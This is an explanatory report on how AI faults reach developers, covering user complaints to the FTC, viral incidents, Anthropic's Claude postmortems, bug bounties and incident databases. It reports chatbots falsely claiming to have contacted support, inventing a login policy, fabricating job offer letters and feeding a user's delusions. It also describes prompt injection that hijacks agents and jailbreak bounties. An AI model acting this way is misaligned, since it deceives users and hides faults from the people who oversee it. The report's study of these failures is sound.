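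Another user, in Pennsylvania, thought a report had already gone in. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said in April 2025 that it had alerted human support, was contacting them every hour and had saved the user's work, none of which was true. A user who believes help is coming has no reason to write to the company, so this kind of fault reduces how often users report it.

Other complainants reached support and got bad advice. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber found that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was prompting him to upgrade to the plan he already had. He says a support specialist gave him a workaround without mentioning that it would switch him to paying by use, and that support stopped replying when he objected. But the problem began on 14 August 2025 and he described it in his complaint as unresolved on 15 August, so he had waited at most a day for a reply. A Team plan customer says support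 first told her a Gmail account could not connect to her files, then a few days later told her it could. She says support then refunded her $600 and deleted her workspace while she was still using it.

Writing to the FTC is a poor way to get a fault fixed. The agency does not respond to each complaint. FedScoop reports that the FTC uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud, so a detailed account of a model's failure can remain in a law enforcement database without the developer seeing it.

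### A support bot that explained a bug away

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor noticed that moving from one computer to another logged them out. When some of them emailed support, an AI bot called "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which did not exist (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*).

The logouts were a real fault. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, traces them to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The bug created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Users had noticed the fault, blamed the right product and written to the right address, but the bot told them that nothing was broken, so anyone who believed it had no reason to write again.

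The company learned of the problem when a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit, said there was no such policy and promised to investigate the logouts. By then some users were reporting that they had cancelled. Truell also said that AI-assisted replies were the "first filter" for support email and that the company would now label them. A label gives users a reason to doubt a reply, but it doesn't alert engineers to the problem. A weekly count of the most common questions might have alerted them, because a sudden cluster of emails about logouts would have looked odd to anyone who knew the login rules had not changed.

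Melanie Warrick, another Cursor customer and co-founder of the healthcare AI start-up Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that she had hit an error that never cleared. Support sent her the same canned answer several times, and she stopped using the tool. Her story did not go viral, and it is public only because a reporter asked.

### What spreads in public

The invented login policy was easy to explain in a sentence, funny to people who distrust AI, and tied to a fault that other readers had also experienced. A post about it could therefore collect confirmations within hours. A screenshot can show a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer, but it can't show that a model has become slightly worse at planning. It also can't show that medical advice is bad, unless the reader already knows.

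Posting is also harder when the conversation is private or embarrassing. According to one FTC complaint, ChatGPT told a man from May to August 2025 that recruiters at large technology companies were considering him. It produced two fake offer letters, one for $96,500 a year and one for $122,000, and encouraged him to show them to his wife. He had 50 screenshots, but posting them would have meant telling everyone that he had believed the story for three months. If the account is accurate, this failure was much worse than a logout bug, but he had no crowd of users with the same problem to back him up.

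Public complaints reach developers fastest when the failure happens in public. Grok answers users on X, where everyone can read its replies. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Screenshots spread at once, and xAI deleted posts and stopped Grok's text replies the same day. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

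The fault was therefore detected and first repaired in less than a day, whereas detection alone took about three days for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o. Nobody had to file a report, and nobody could dispute what Grok had written. This speed is little evidence of how xAI would have handled the same fault in private chats, where the people most likely to receive extremist answers would have been those who had written extremist messages. Many of them would have been pleased with the answers.

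### Claude in August 2025

Anthropic's two postmortems describe faults that were much harder to see. The first fault of 2025 began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. These servers, set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer documents, gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% on 31 August.

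The fault affected users unevenly, which the average does not show. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model for the same task saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the share of misrouted requests never passed 0.18%.

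The second fault began on 25 August and made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from code that went live at about the same time. To write each token (a word or part of a word), Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and draws one at random from the most likely. Some steps ran at a lower numerical precision than others, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes left out of the draw. Anthropic had noticed a case of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. Because of this bug, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model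 configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together).

A user could not have written a prompt that reliably reproduced this last fault, because the failure depended on things outside the prompt, including whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

Anthropic says that users began reporting worse answers in early August and that the growing number of reports led it to investigate late that month. It fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, though the fix did not reach Amazon's service until 18 September. Anthropic does not give the date it recognised the routing fault, but detection must have taken between about three weeks and 30 days, which leaves at most about a week for the first repair. Most of the harm to users therefore came from slow recognition.

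Anthropic's own tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A test that checks only the final result can therefore pass a run that went wrong along the way. Test scores also varied from run to run even when nothing had changed. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could open. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which had looked routine.

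Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated status updates, shows how the company's understanding of the faults developed. On 9 September it announced that it had found two faults and thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped isolate them. On 12 September it added that the second fault also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3, a finding prompted by user reports. The postmortem of 17 September listed three faults.

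### Claude in spring 2026

The first of the three changes in 2026 was a response to some users' complaints that Claude Code, on its high setting for reasoning effort, thought for so long that it seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Selection bias affected this decision because users who were content with slow, careful answers had no reason to write in. They did so once the answers got worse.

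Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, with notices at start-up and a selector on the screen, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on 7 April. The company had known about the change from the first day, having made it on purpose and announced it in the product, but it took most of the 34 days to accept that the change was a mistake.

The second change, on 26 March, contained the bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had sat idle. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported reaching their usage limits too soon. A support team could easily have treated those reports as a separate problem and sent them to the people who handle billing. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

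On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between steps and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with it. But engineers were still investigating the earlier complaints by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and running a wider set of tests after each removal. One test showed that the new line lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

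| Fault or change | Start | First fix | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept | 30 | Worse answers, often for a whole session |
| Corrupted output | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sept | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept (Haiku 3.5), 12 Sept (Opus 3) | 10 and 18 | Likeliest word sometimes missing |
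| Lower default effort | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr | 34 | Less careful work |
| Repeated loss of reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits reached early |
| Limits on length | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr | 4 | Worse code |

The most visible fault of 2025, the foreign characters, lasted the shortest time, as one would expect if visibility speeds up detection. But Anthropic began investigating only days after that fault appeared, so visibility may not be the only reason. The same caveat applies to the four days in April 2026, when someone was already investigating.

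The table also helps explain why the faults looked like random variation. An engineer facing many complaints looks for something they share, such as a model, a platform or a starting date. On 1 September 2025 the complaints had no such common feature. Some came from Sonnet 4 users whose requests went to the wrong servers, some from Sonnet 4 users who saw foreign characters in their answers, and some from users of other models affected by the token fault. Many people using the same models had no trouble. No single explanation fit most of the complaints. Overlapping faults also make a correct repair look useless. When Anthropic removed the cause of the foreign characters on 2 September, the other two faults kept producing complaints.

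Claude Code users would have seen its quality decline in early March 2026 and again in late March, improve somewhat in the second week of April, and decline again on April 16. Anthropic's staff were less likely to notice these changes, because many used a version meant for testing new features. The company has since promised that more of them will use the public version.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

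Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code, the most detailed of that spring, was based on an analysis of session logs. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published a version of the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explained that Claude had written it from his data. It covers 6,852 session files from four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April 2026.

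Its best measure is how many files Claude read per edit. The figure was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 from 13 February to 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Unlike the complaint that "Claude has got lazy", this measure gives developers something to test. Anyone with access to the logs can count files read per edit for thousands of users and for every day since the last release.

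Other parts of the analysis are weaker than the news coverage suggested. One widely quoted finding is that cases of Claude giving up early or dodging responsibility rose from zero to ten a day. A script counted these cases by watching for certain phrases. The user wrote it because Claude had started to behave this way, and added each phrase after a particular incident. The count before 8 March may therefore be zero mainly because nobody was counting yet.

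The work also changed during the period, so some of the decline could come from harder or less closely supervised work. In February the user ran one to three sessions at once. In early March this rose to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, and logged requests rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March. Judging by the percentages, the good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. That makes one person's habits a less likely explanation, though colleagues on the same projects are not independent witnesses.

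The user's analysis attributed the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning. In the logs, 1.5% of the reasoning was hidden on 5 March and all of it by 12 March, just as complaints grew. But bcherny replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. The default effort had dropped about a day before the hiding began, so the dates fitted both changes, and the user blamed the wrong one.

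The user was right that Claude was reasoning less. The analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a coded signature stored with it, and found that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of it was hidden. Cherny did not dispute the fall, but pointed to the lower default effort and to an earlier change, on 9 February, that let the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's postmortem does not list the February change as a fault, and the number of files read per edit was already falling in the middle of that month. It is still unclear whether the February decline came from that change or from the user's own work.

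Another popular theory was that Anthropic quietly made Claude worse at busy times to save computing power. The analysis tested this by comparing hours of the day. After 8 March, the estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours, when the theory predicts it should be longer. The analysis still concluded that load was the cause, based partly on data from late-night hours, one of which had only 13 samples. Anthropic denied the theory in both postmortems. Outsiders cannot check the denial, and the company has an obvious interest in making it, but the causes the postmortems describe are specific and would explain the symptoms.

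Users understandably suspected rationing. Fortune, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic had moved its business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple the cost for heavy users. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort, partly to reduce users' waiting time and partly to make their usage limits last longer. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in the 2026 postmortem that "We never intentionally degrade our models", unless deliberately trading some quality for speed doesn't count as degrading them.

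LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that seven weeks without an explanation made the speculation worse, and that users had assumed the problem was their own. "Silence" is a little unfair, given the notice in the product and Cherny's reply. But notices are easy to miss. One programmer told Cherny that he had lost perhaps a day because he didn't know about the new default until the quality of Claude's work collapsed.

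### Telling false alarms from real faults

Nobody seems to have measured how often a wave of public complaints occurs without an underlying fault. The published cases are a biased sample, because companies write postmortems when they find a fault. Even within a confirmed case, some complaints may be mistaken. Anthropic could not reproduce the token fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so it never learned whether that fault had affected the model.

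The FTC files contain several kinds of false alarm. One person lost thousands of dollars to a fake job site with "openai" in its address. Others confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. Many complaints are about prices, usage limits or the withdrawal of an old model, which are company decisions rather than malfunctions. Several people offer ChatGPT responses admitting fault as proof. One wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had independently confirmed that OpenAI stole his ideas.

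ChatGPT apparently confirmed a worried man's fear that OpenAI had stolen ideas. Its response is quite good evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, but worthless as evidence about OpenAI, because ChatGPT has no way to verify the claim. Triage staff who judge a report by whether its claims are credible would discard this one. The people harmed most by a chatbot that feeds delusions may write the least believable reports, so the developer needs to read those reports for what the model said.

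When a complaint includes an example, the obvious check is to run it. Intermittent faults make this less simple than it sounds. If a fault affects a share p of runs, independently of one another, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, an engineer needs 18 runs if it occurs in 16% of them and 373 if it occurs in 0.8%. An engineer who tries ten times has only an 8% chance of seeing the rarer fault, so ten clean runs are almost no evidence that it is absent. These figures also assume that the engineer's requests go through the same servers and software as the user's.

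Comparing the dates of complaints and changes helps if the company's list of changes is complete. In August 2025, the change that caused the jump in complaints was too routine for anyone to suspect. In March 2026, two changes came so close together that dates alone could not show which was responsible. When this happens, a developer can reverse each change for a different random group of users and see which group has fewer problems.

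It also helps to measure something that rumours are unlikely to affect much, such as the number of files Claude reads before an edit. After reading that Claude has got worse, people may complain more, interrupt it more and forgive it less, even if nothing has changed. The analysis of the 6,852 sessions suggested that Anthropic also watch for corrections such as "no, keep going" across all users. An increase in these corrections would be a useful warning, but a rumour could also cause one.

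Developers can deal with rumours more directly by keeping a random set of users, called a holdback group, on the old version for a while. In an invented example, a service keeps 50,000 of its million users on the old version, and 3 users in 1,000 normally complain each week. A viral post claims that the new version is worse, and complaints double to 6 in 1,000 in both groups. Since the holdback users don't have the new version, the rise must come from the post or from something else that affects everyone. If the new version's users complain at a rate of 9 in 1,000 while the holdback group stays at 6, the extra 3 are evidence of a real fault. Chance alone would move the holdback group's rate by about 0.35 in 1,000. Differences smaller than about 1 in 1,000 would be hard to trust, so the method would miss a rare fault. Users must also not know which version they have, or the post will affect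 the two groups differently.

Anthropic now plans to more gradually release changes that might reduce quality, which would allow a comparison of this kind for a few days or weeks. Such a comparison would not have revealed the misrouted requests of August 2025 if both groups had shared the same servers, because the fault would have affected both equally.

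## Bug bounties and reports from outside researchers

Bug bounty hunters look for faults deliberately, whereas most people who complain to a developer ran into one while trying to do something else. The developer publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of fault it wants to know about and will pay for. A researcher who finds a qualifying fault sends in the steps to reproduce it, often through a company such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne that runs bounties for others. Reviewers try the steps, judge how serious the fault is and pass the report to a team that can fix it. The developer then pays the researcher, repairs the fault and sometimes lets the researcher publish the details.

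A reproducible report can cut the detection delay to hours, but every rule that makes reports easier to handle also keeps some faults out.

### What the scope leaves out

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 to collect reports of abuse and safety risks that do not count as security holes. Much of the scope concerns agents, AI products that act for the user, for example by browsing websites or handling email. The scope includes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that an agent reads and follows, such as to send the attacker the user's private data. OpenAI also accepts reports of leaks of its proprietary information and ways around its account bans.

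OpenAI's bounty program excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce answers its developer has forbidden. OpenAI may pay for faults outside the listed categories if the report shows a direct path to user harm and offers "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

That condition suits ordinary software, where the remedy may be to add a missing permission check, much better than it suits a model's general tendencies. A researcher who had thoroughly documented GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 could have suggested little beyond going back to the old version, because the causes lay in training that outsiders could not see.

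The 2026 programme is still broader than what came before. Under OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules, researchers could not report problems with a model's behaviour through Bugcrowd or receive a reward for them. OpenAI directed such reports to a feedback form.

Google opened a comparable programme in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that it pays for faults such as harmful actions by an AI product, theft of sensitive data and theft of a model, but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, meaning cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twelve systems for reporting AI faults, differs on prompt attacks, finding that Google defines four kinds and accepts three. Google asks researchers to report problems with content through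 the feedback functions inside its products rather than through the programme, so an expert's documented case arrives by the same route as other users' complaints.

Companies have a sensible reason to exclude jailbreaks from bounties. A bounty works best when a reviewer can confirm a fault and an engineer can fix it permanently. But people can keep finding new wordings that get past a model's safeguards, so a company that paid for each one could spend a lot without making the model much safer.

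A report can also go to the wrong team. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced researchers don't know which to use. At OpenAI, the safety and security teams both sort incoming reports and may pass them to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme need not start again. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined AI companies' disclosure policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and, according to Longpre and colleagues, found that many companies had no clearly defined channel.

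### Faults that happen less than half the time

OpenAI requires that a reported prompt injection attack work at least 50% of the time. A model's output varies, so a researcher who tries enough times can get many kinds of misbehaviour to happen once. The threshold spares reviewers from investigating these flukes.

But a fault can be dangerous even if it doesn't occur reliably. Suppose a planted instruction hijacks an agent 5% of the time. That rate is far below the threshold, yet if a million agents read the instruction, the attacker controls about 50,000 of them. An attacker who can try the same agent repeatedly, with an independent 5% chance each time, has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

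Luck also affects whether a fault near the threshold is accepted. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many times a reviewer tries an attack, but suppose the reviewer tries it ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail this check 38% of the time, while one with a rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time. A researcher who wants to be paid therefore has good reason to work on attacks that succeed almost every time.

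### What the rewards attract

The largest rewards are for reporting security holes. In *Security on the Path to AGI*, OpenAI (2025) raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. Its safety bounty pays at most $7,500, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that this amount requires a severe, consistently reproducible fault and clear recommended fixes. OpenAI runs a separate biology bounty for one kind of jailbreak.

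| Programme | Top reward | Pays for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | $100,000 | Security holes in products and infrastructure |
| OpenAI biology bounty | $50,000 | Jailbreaks that defeat a set biology test |
| Google AI bounty | $30,000 | Harmful actions, data theft, model theft |
| OpenAI safety bounty | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls |

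Someone who can find both security holes and safety faults has an obvious reason to look for security holes, though the maximum payments may exaggerate the difference between the two bounties. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95 in the security bounty and $500 in the safety bounty. The safety average comes from only two rewarded reports, since the programme was a few days old.

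Quinn also gives a total of 417 rewarded faults for the security bounty. OpenAI does not appear to publish how many reports its reviewers rejected, so outsiders cannot work out what share were valid. It also does not appear to publish how long its reviewers take.

### A bounty that informs only the developer

OpenAI's biology bounty rewards universal jailbreaks, meaning single prompts that get past a model's safeguards on every question in a set. The version for GPT-5.5 opened in April 2026 and offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat the safeguards on all five of its biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000.

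Applicants to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) give their name, affiliation and experience. Those whom OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Secrecy makes sense here because a published method could help someone make a biological weapon. But it also means that OpenAI may learn of a weakness that other developers' models share without those developers finding out. Outsiders also cannot tell why OpenAI raised the reward. The safeguards may have become harder to defeat, or OpenAI may have wanted more applicants. OpenAI could publish the number of valid reports and how long each repair took without revealing any method.

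The scope is narrow even for admitted researchers. The April terms covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, so the same weakness in another product would not have qualified.

### From report to repair

Most published repair times are for ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models are changing the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the companies responsible. Companies have 120 days before the initiative may publish a flaw. For the flaws they fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians, all just under the limit, suggest that the deadline determines how quickly companies release fixes.

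Google took a median of 50 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. This could be because those reports contain better evidence, or because AI systems find flaws that are easier to fix.

These figures cover both the reviewers' checks and the repair, so they combine the last part of the detection delay with the whole repair delay.

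Developers responded differently to reports of the same flaw. In June 2025, researchers told 28 providers of language models about a side-channel attack, which extracts private information from indirect traces of a system's activity (*Whisper Leak*, 2025). OpenAI and xAI had fixed the flaw by August, Mistral AI by September and Microsoft by October. Several other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

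All 28 had received the same technical description, so the quality of the report cannot explain the difference. Microsoft's security response centre helped the researchers contact companies, help that an independent researcher would usually lack. The flaw was in how services transmit data, which engineers can change without retraining a model, so faults in a model's behaviour may well take longer to fix.

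### The flood of AI-written reports

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report of a fault that does not exist. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why reviewers reject bounty reports, describes submissions with fabricated evidence that look credible at first and take reviewers a long time to disprove.

The best-known bounty to close because of low-quality reports was for curl, a free program for transferring data. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty in January 2026 after almost seven years. He wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty program* that the "never-ending slop submissions" took a serious mental toll. He had asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it, and the ones he banned could open new accounts. By the end, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), fewer than 5% of reports described a real vulnerability.

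Google, which has far more staff than curl, had the same problem. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes the rules page on the halt and Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* adds that Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain and that its AI bounty remains open. The halt therefore does not block reports about Google's AI products, but a similar surge in invalid reports could close that channel too.

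Some AI-written reports are good. *Copilot or Culprit?* examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (scripts or inputs meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of others. The AI rejection rate is far below a "vast majority", but the two claims are compatible because the study covers bug reports in general and this figure covers only those with a reproducer. Cash rewards encourage people to submit guesses, many of them without a reproducer. The study also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux operating system, who has seen AI submissions shift from junk to "real reports".

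The natural defence is to demand proof. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as now preferring short reports that contain "only a reproducer" and whatever else its staff need to check and route the fault. This should save reviewers much time. For AI systems, it also strengthens the bias towards faults that can be reproduced on demand, so a developer that adopts it will hear even less about intermittent ones.

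### The case for shared reports and legal protection

In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 33 co-authors, proposed a broader system. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, the paper calls for protection for researchers, better reporting and infrastructure for coordination. Longpre told Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, that people who find a flaw now either email the developer, who may never mention it again, or shame the developer on social media; neither ensures that the flaw is fixed.

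The paper's argument starts from the fact that a flaw in one model often exists in others. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, write that the paper, which HackerOne staff helped write, calls for standard flaw reports, clear rules for testing and a central hub to collect and share reports. Today, whoever finds a flaw has to share it themselves, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

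A standard report format should also make triage faster. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name.

Researchers need legal protection because companies' terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", and a company could apply these terms to ordinary safety research. For example, showing that an attack works half the time may require running it hundreds of times with a script. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. OpenAI's 2024 rules extended this promise to researchers studying model behaviour, even though the company would not pay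 them. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone testing agents' connections to outside services to obey those services' terms as well.

A company's promise cannot override criminal law either. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, merely keeping the evidence may be a crime. Of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on such material.

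### Objections, and what has changed

The proposal borrows from software security, where outside disclosure has made companies release fixes faster. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. A program usually either has a flaw or does not, whereas a repair to a model may only reduce the fraction of conversations in which it misbehaves. Developers can also change a model without changing the product's name, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a fault is gone. People also disagree about which behaviours are faults.

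A hub that stores reports of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Publishing the flaws is also risky, particularly if a developer has no quick fix. As a compromise, the Whisper Leak researchers waited about five months, then published even though some providers had done nothing. The paper warned those providers' customers but also gave attackers the same information.

The volume of reports may be the hardest objection to answer after the events at curl and Google. If one report in twenty is valid and a shared form sends all twenty to twelve companies, reviewers have to read 240 copies, 228 of them invalid. A coordinator could avoid this by checking each report once and forwarding only the valid ones, as long as somebody paid its reviewers.

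Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a working version of the shared form, also called FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. It requires six answers, offers up to 30 fields and produces a report that software can read and route. It does not store the reports centrally, which reduces the risk of theft. One possible recipient is Carnegie Mellon University, whose software engineering institute already coordinates repairs among software companies and could do the same for AI flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but at launch the system delivered reports to only a few organisations.

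## Incident databases and mandatory reports

The people who compile incident databases work mostly from newspaper articles, rather than reporting failures directly to the developer as bounty hunters do. The developer has probably already read those articles, so it seldom first learns of its own product's failure from a database. It can still learn that a competitor's product failed in the same way, or that several of its own failures are similar. How much it learns depends on which failures become entries and how detailed the entries are.

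### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers and editors. Anyone can submit a link, and an editor decides whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Later articles about the same event go into the same entry. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most were news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Most contributors come across an article and send it in. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1,618.

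The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor called AIM. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM uses a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because AIM may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. For example, a death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement could become three entries.

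The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publishing them. It covers disputes that the others might leave out, such as one over Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 905 AIAAIC incidents in May 2024, when the AIID had 657.

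For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged all three databases, using language models to discard hazards and group records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 were in the AIID, AIAAIC or both, and the other 6,129 were only in AIM. The AIID had only about 1,600 entries at the time, so AIAAIC probably supplied at least 1,200 incidents that the AIID lacked.

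The entries contain little that an engineer could use. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields that the AIID and AIAAIC shared: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer (the organisation using it). None of these gives the cause. The AIID's founders took aviation as their model and hoped that developers would learn from one another's mistakes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025) conclude that press reports contain too little detail for that. The AIID has tried to get companies' own accounts, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began had a response.

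Richards and colleagues mention a researcher who identified 24 sources of risk from public reports on the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. He could do so because government investigators had examined the crash and published their findings, which almost never happens with a chatbot.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples below illustrate them.

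| Filter | Passes easily | Often drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can tell that harm occurred | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | A credit model scores some postcodes slightly too low |
| Attribution: people recognise it as an AI failure | A chatbot tells a student to die | An employer rejects an applicant without mentioning that software ranked the applications |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | A chatbot's public post, which readers screenshot | Bad advice that a voice assistant gives aloud |
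| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | A family files a lawsuit | A company settles with the victim in confidence |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | A story in *The Guardian* | A story in a small local paper, in a language no editor reads |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | A fatal crash | People's gradual loss of a skill they have handed over to AI |

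As with users' reports, the chances of passing each filter multiply together. If each chance were 90%, about 53% of such incidents would become entries. At 50%, fewer than 2% would. Mengesha and colleagues think slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote communities are the least likely to get through. They imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern.

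The last filter also removes faults that developers care a lot about. OpenAI's goblin problem harmed nobody, so it didn't count as an incident under these definitions. The slightly worse code that Claude wrote for some users in August 2025 didn't count either, unless someone could identify a specific harm it caused.

Databases have an advantage over ratings and support tickets, which come from users, because journalists can also report harm to people who were not using the system. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Most harmed people who had not been using the system, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic image.

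Even then, the news may not reach a developer who can act on it. Misuse by criminals and other malicious actors made up 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. In 1,706 of these, the records named no provider or deployer of the system. An article about a scam video, for example, rarely identifies the program used to make the video.

### Two entries, then twelve

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their software found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It also estimated how many instances of harm each entry described. These estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

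The two entries for 2024 each described one person's suicide. Of the twelve for 2025, six described individual cases, three described safety tests in which researchers elicited dangerous answers, and three were summaries covering many people. Two of those summaries accounted for almost all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

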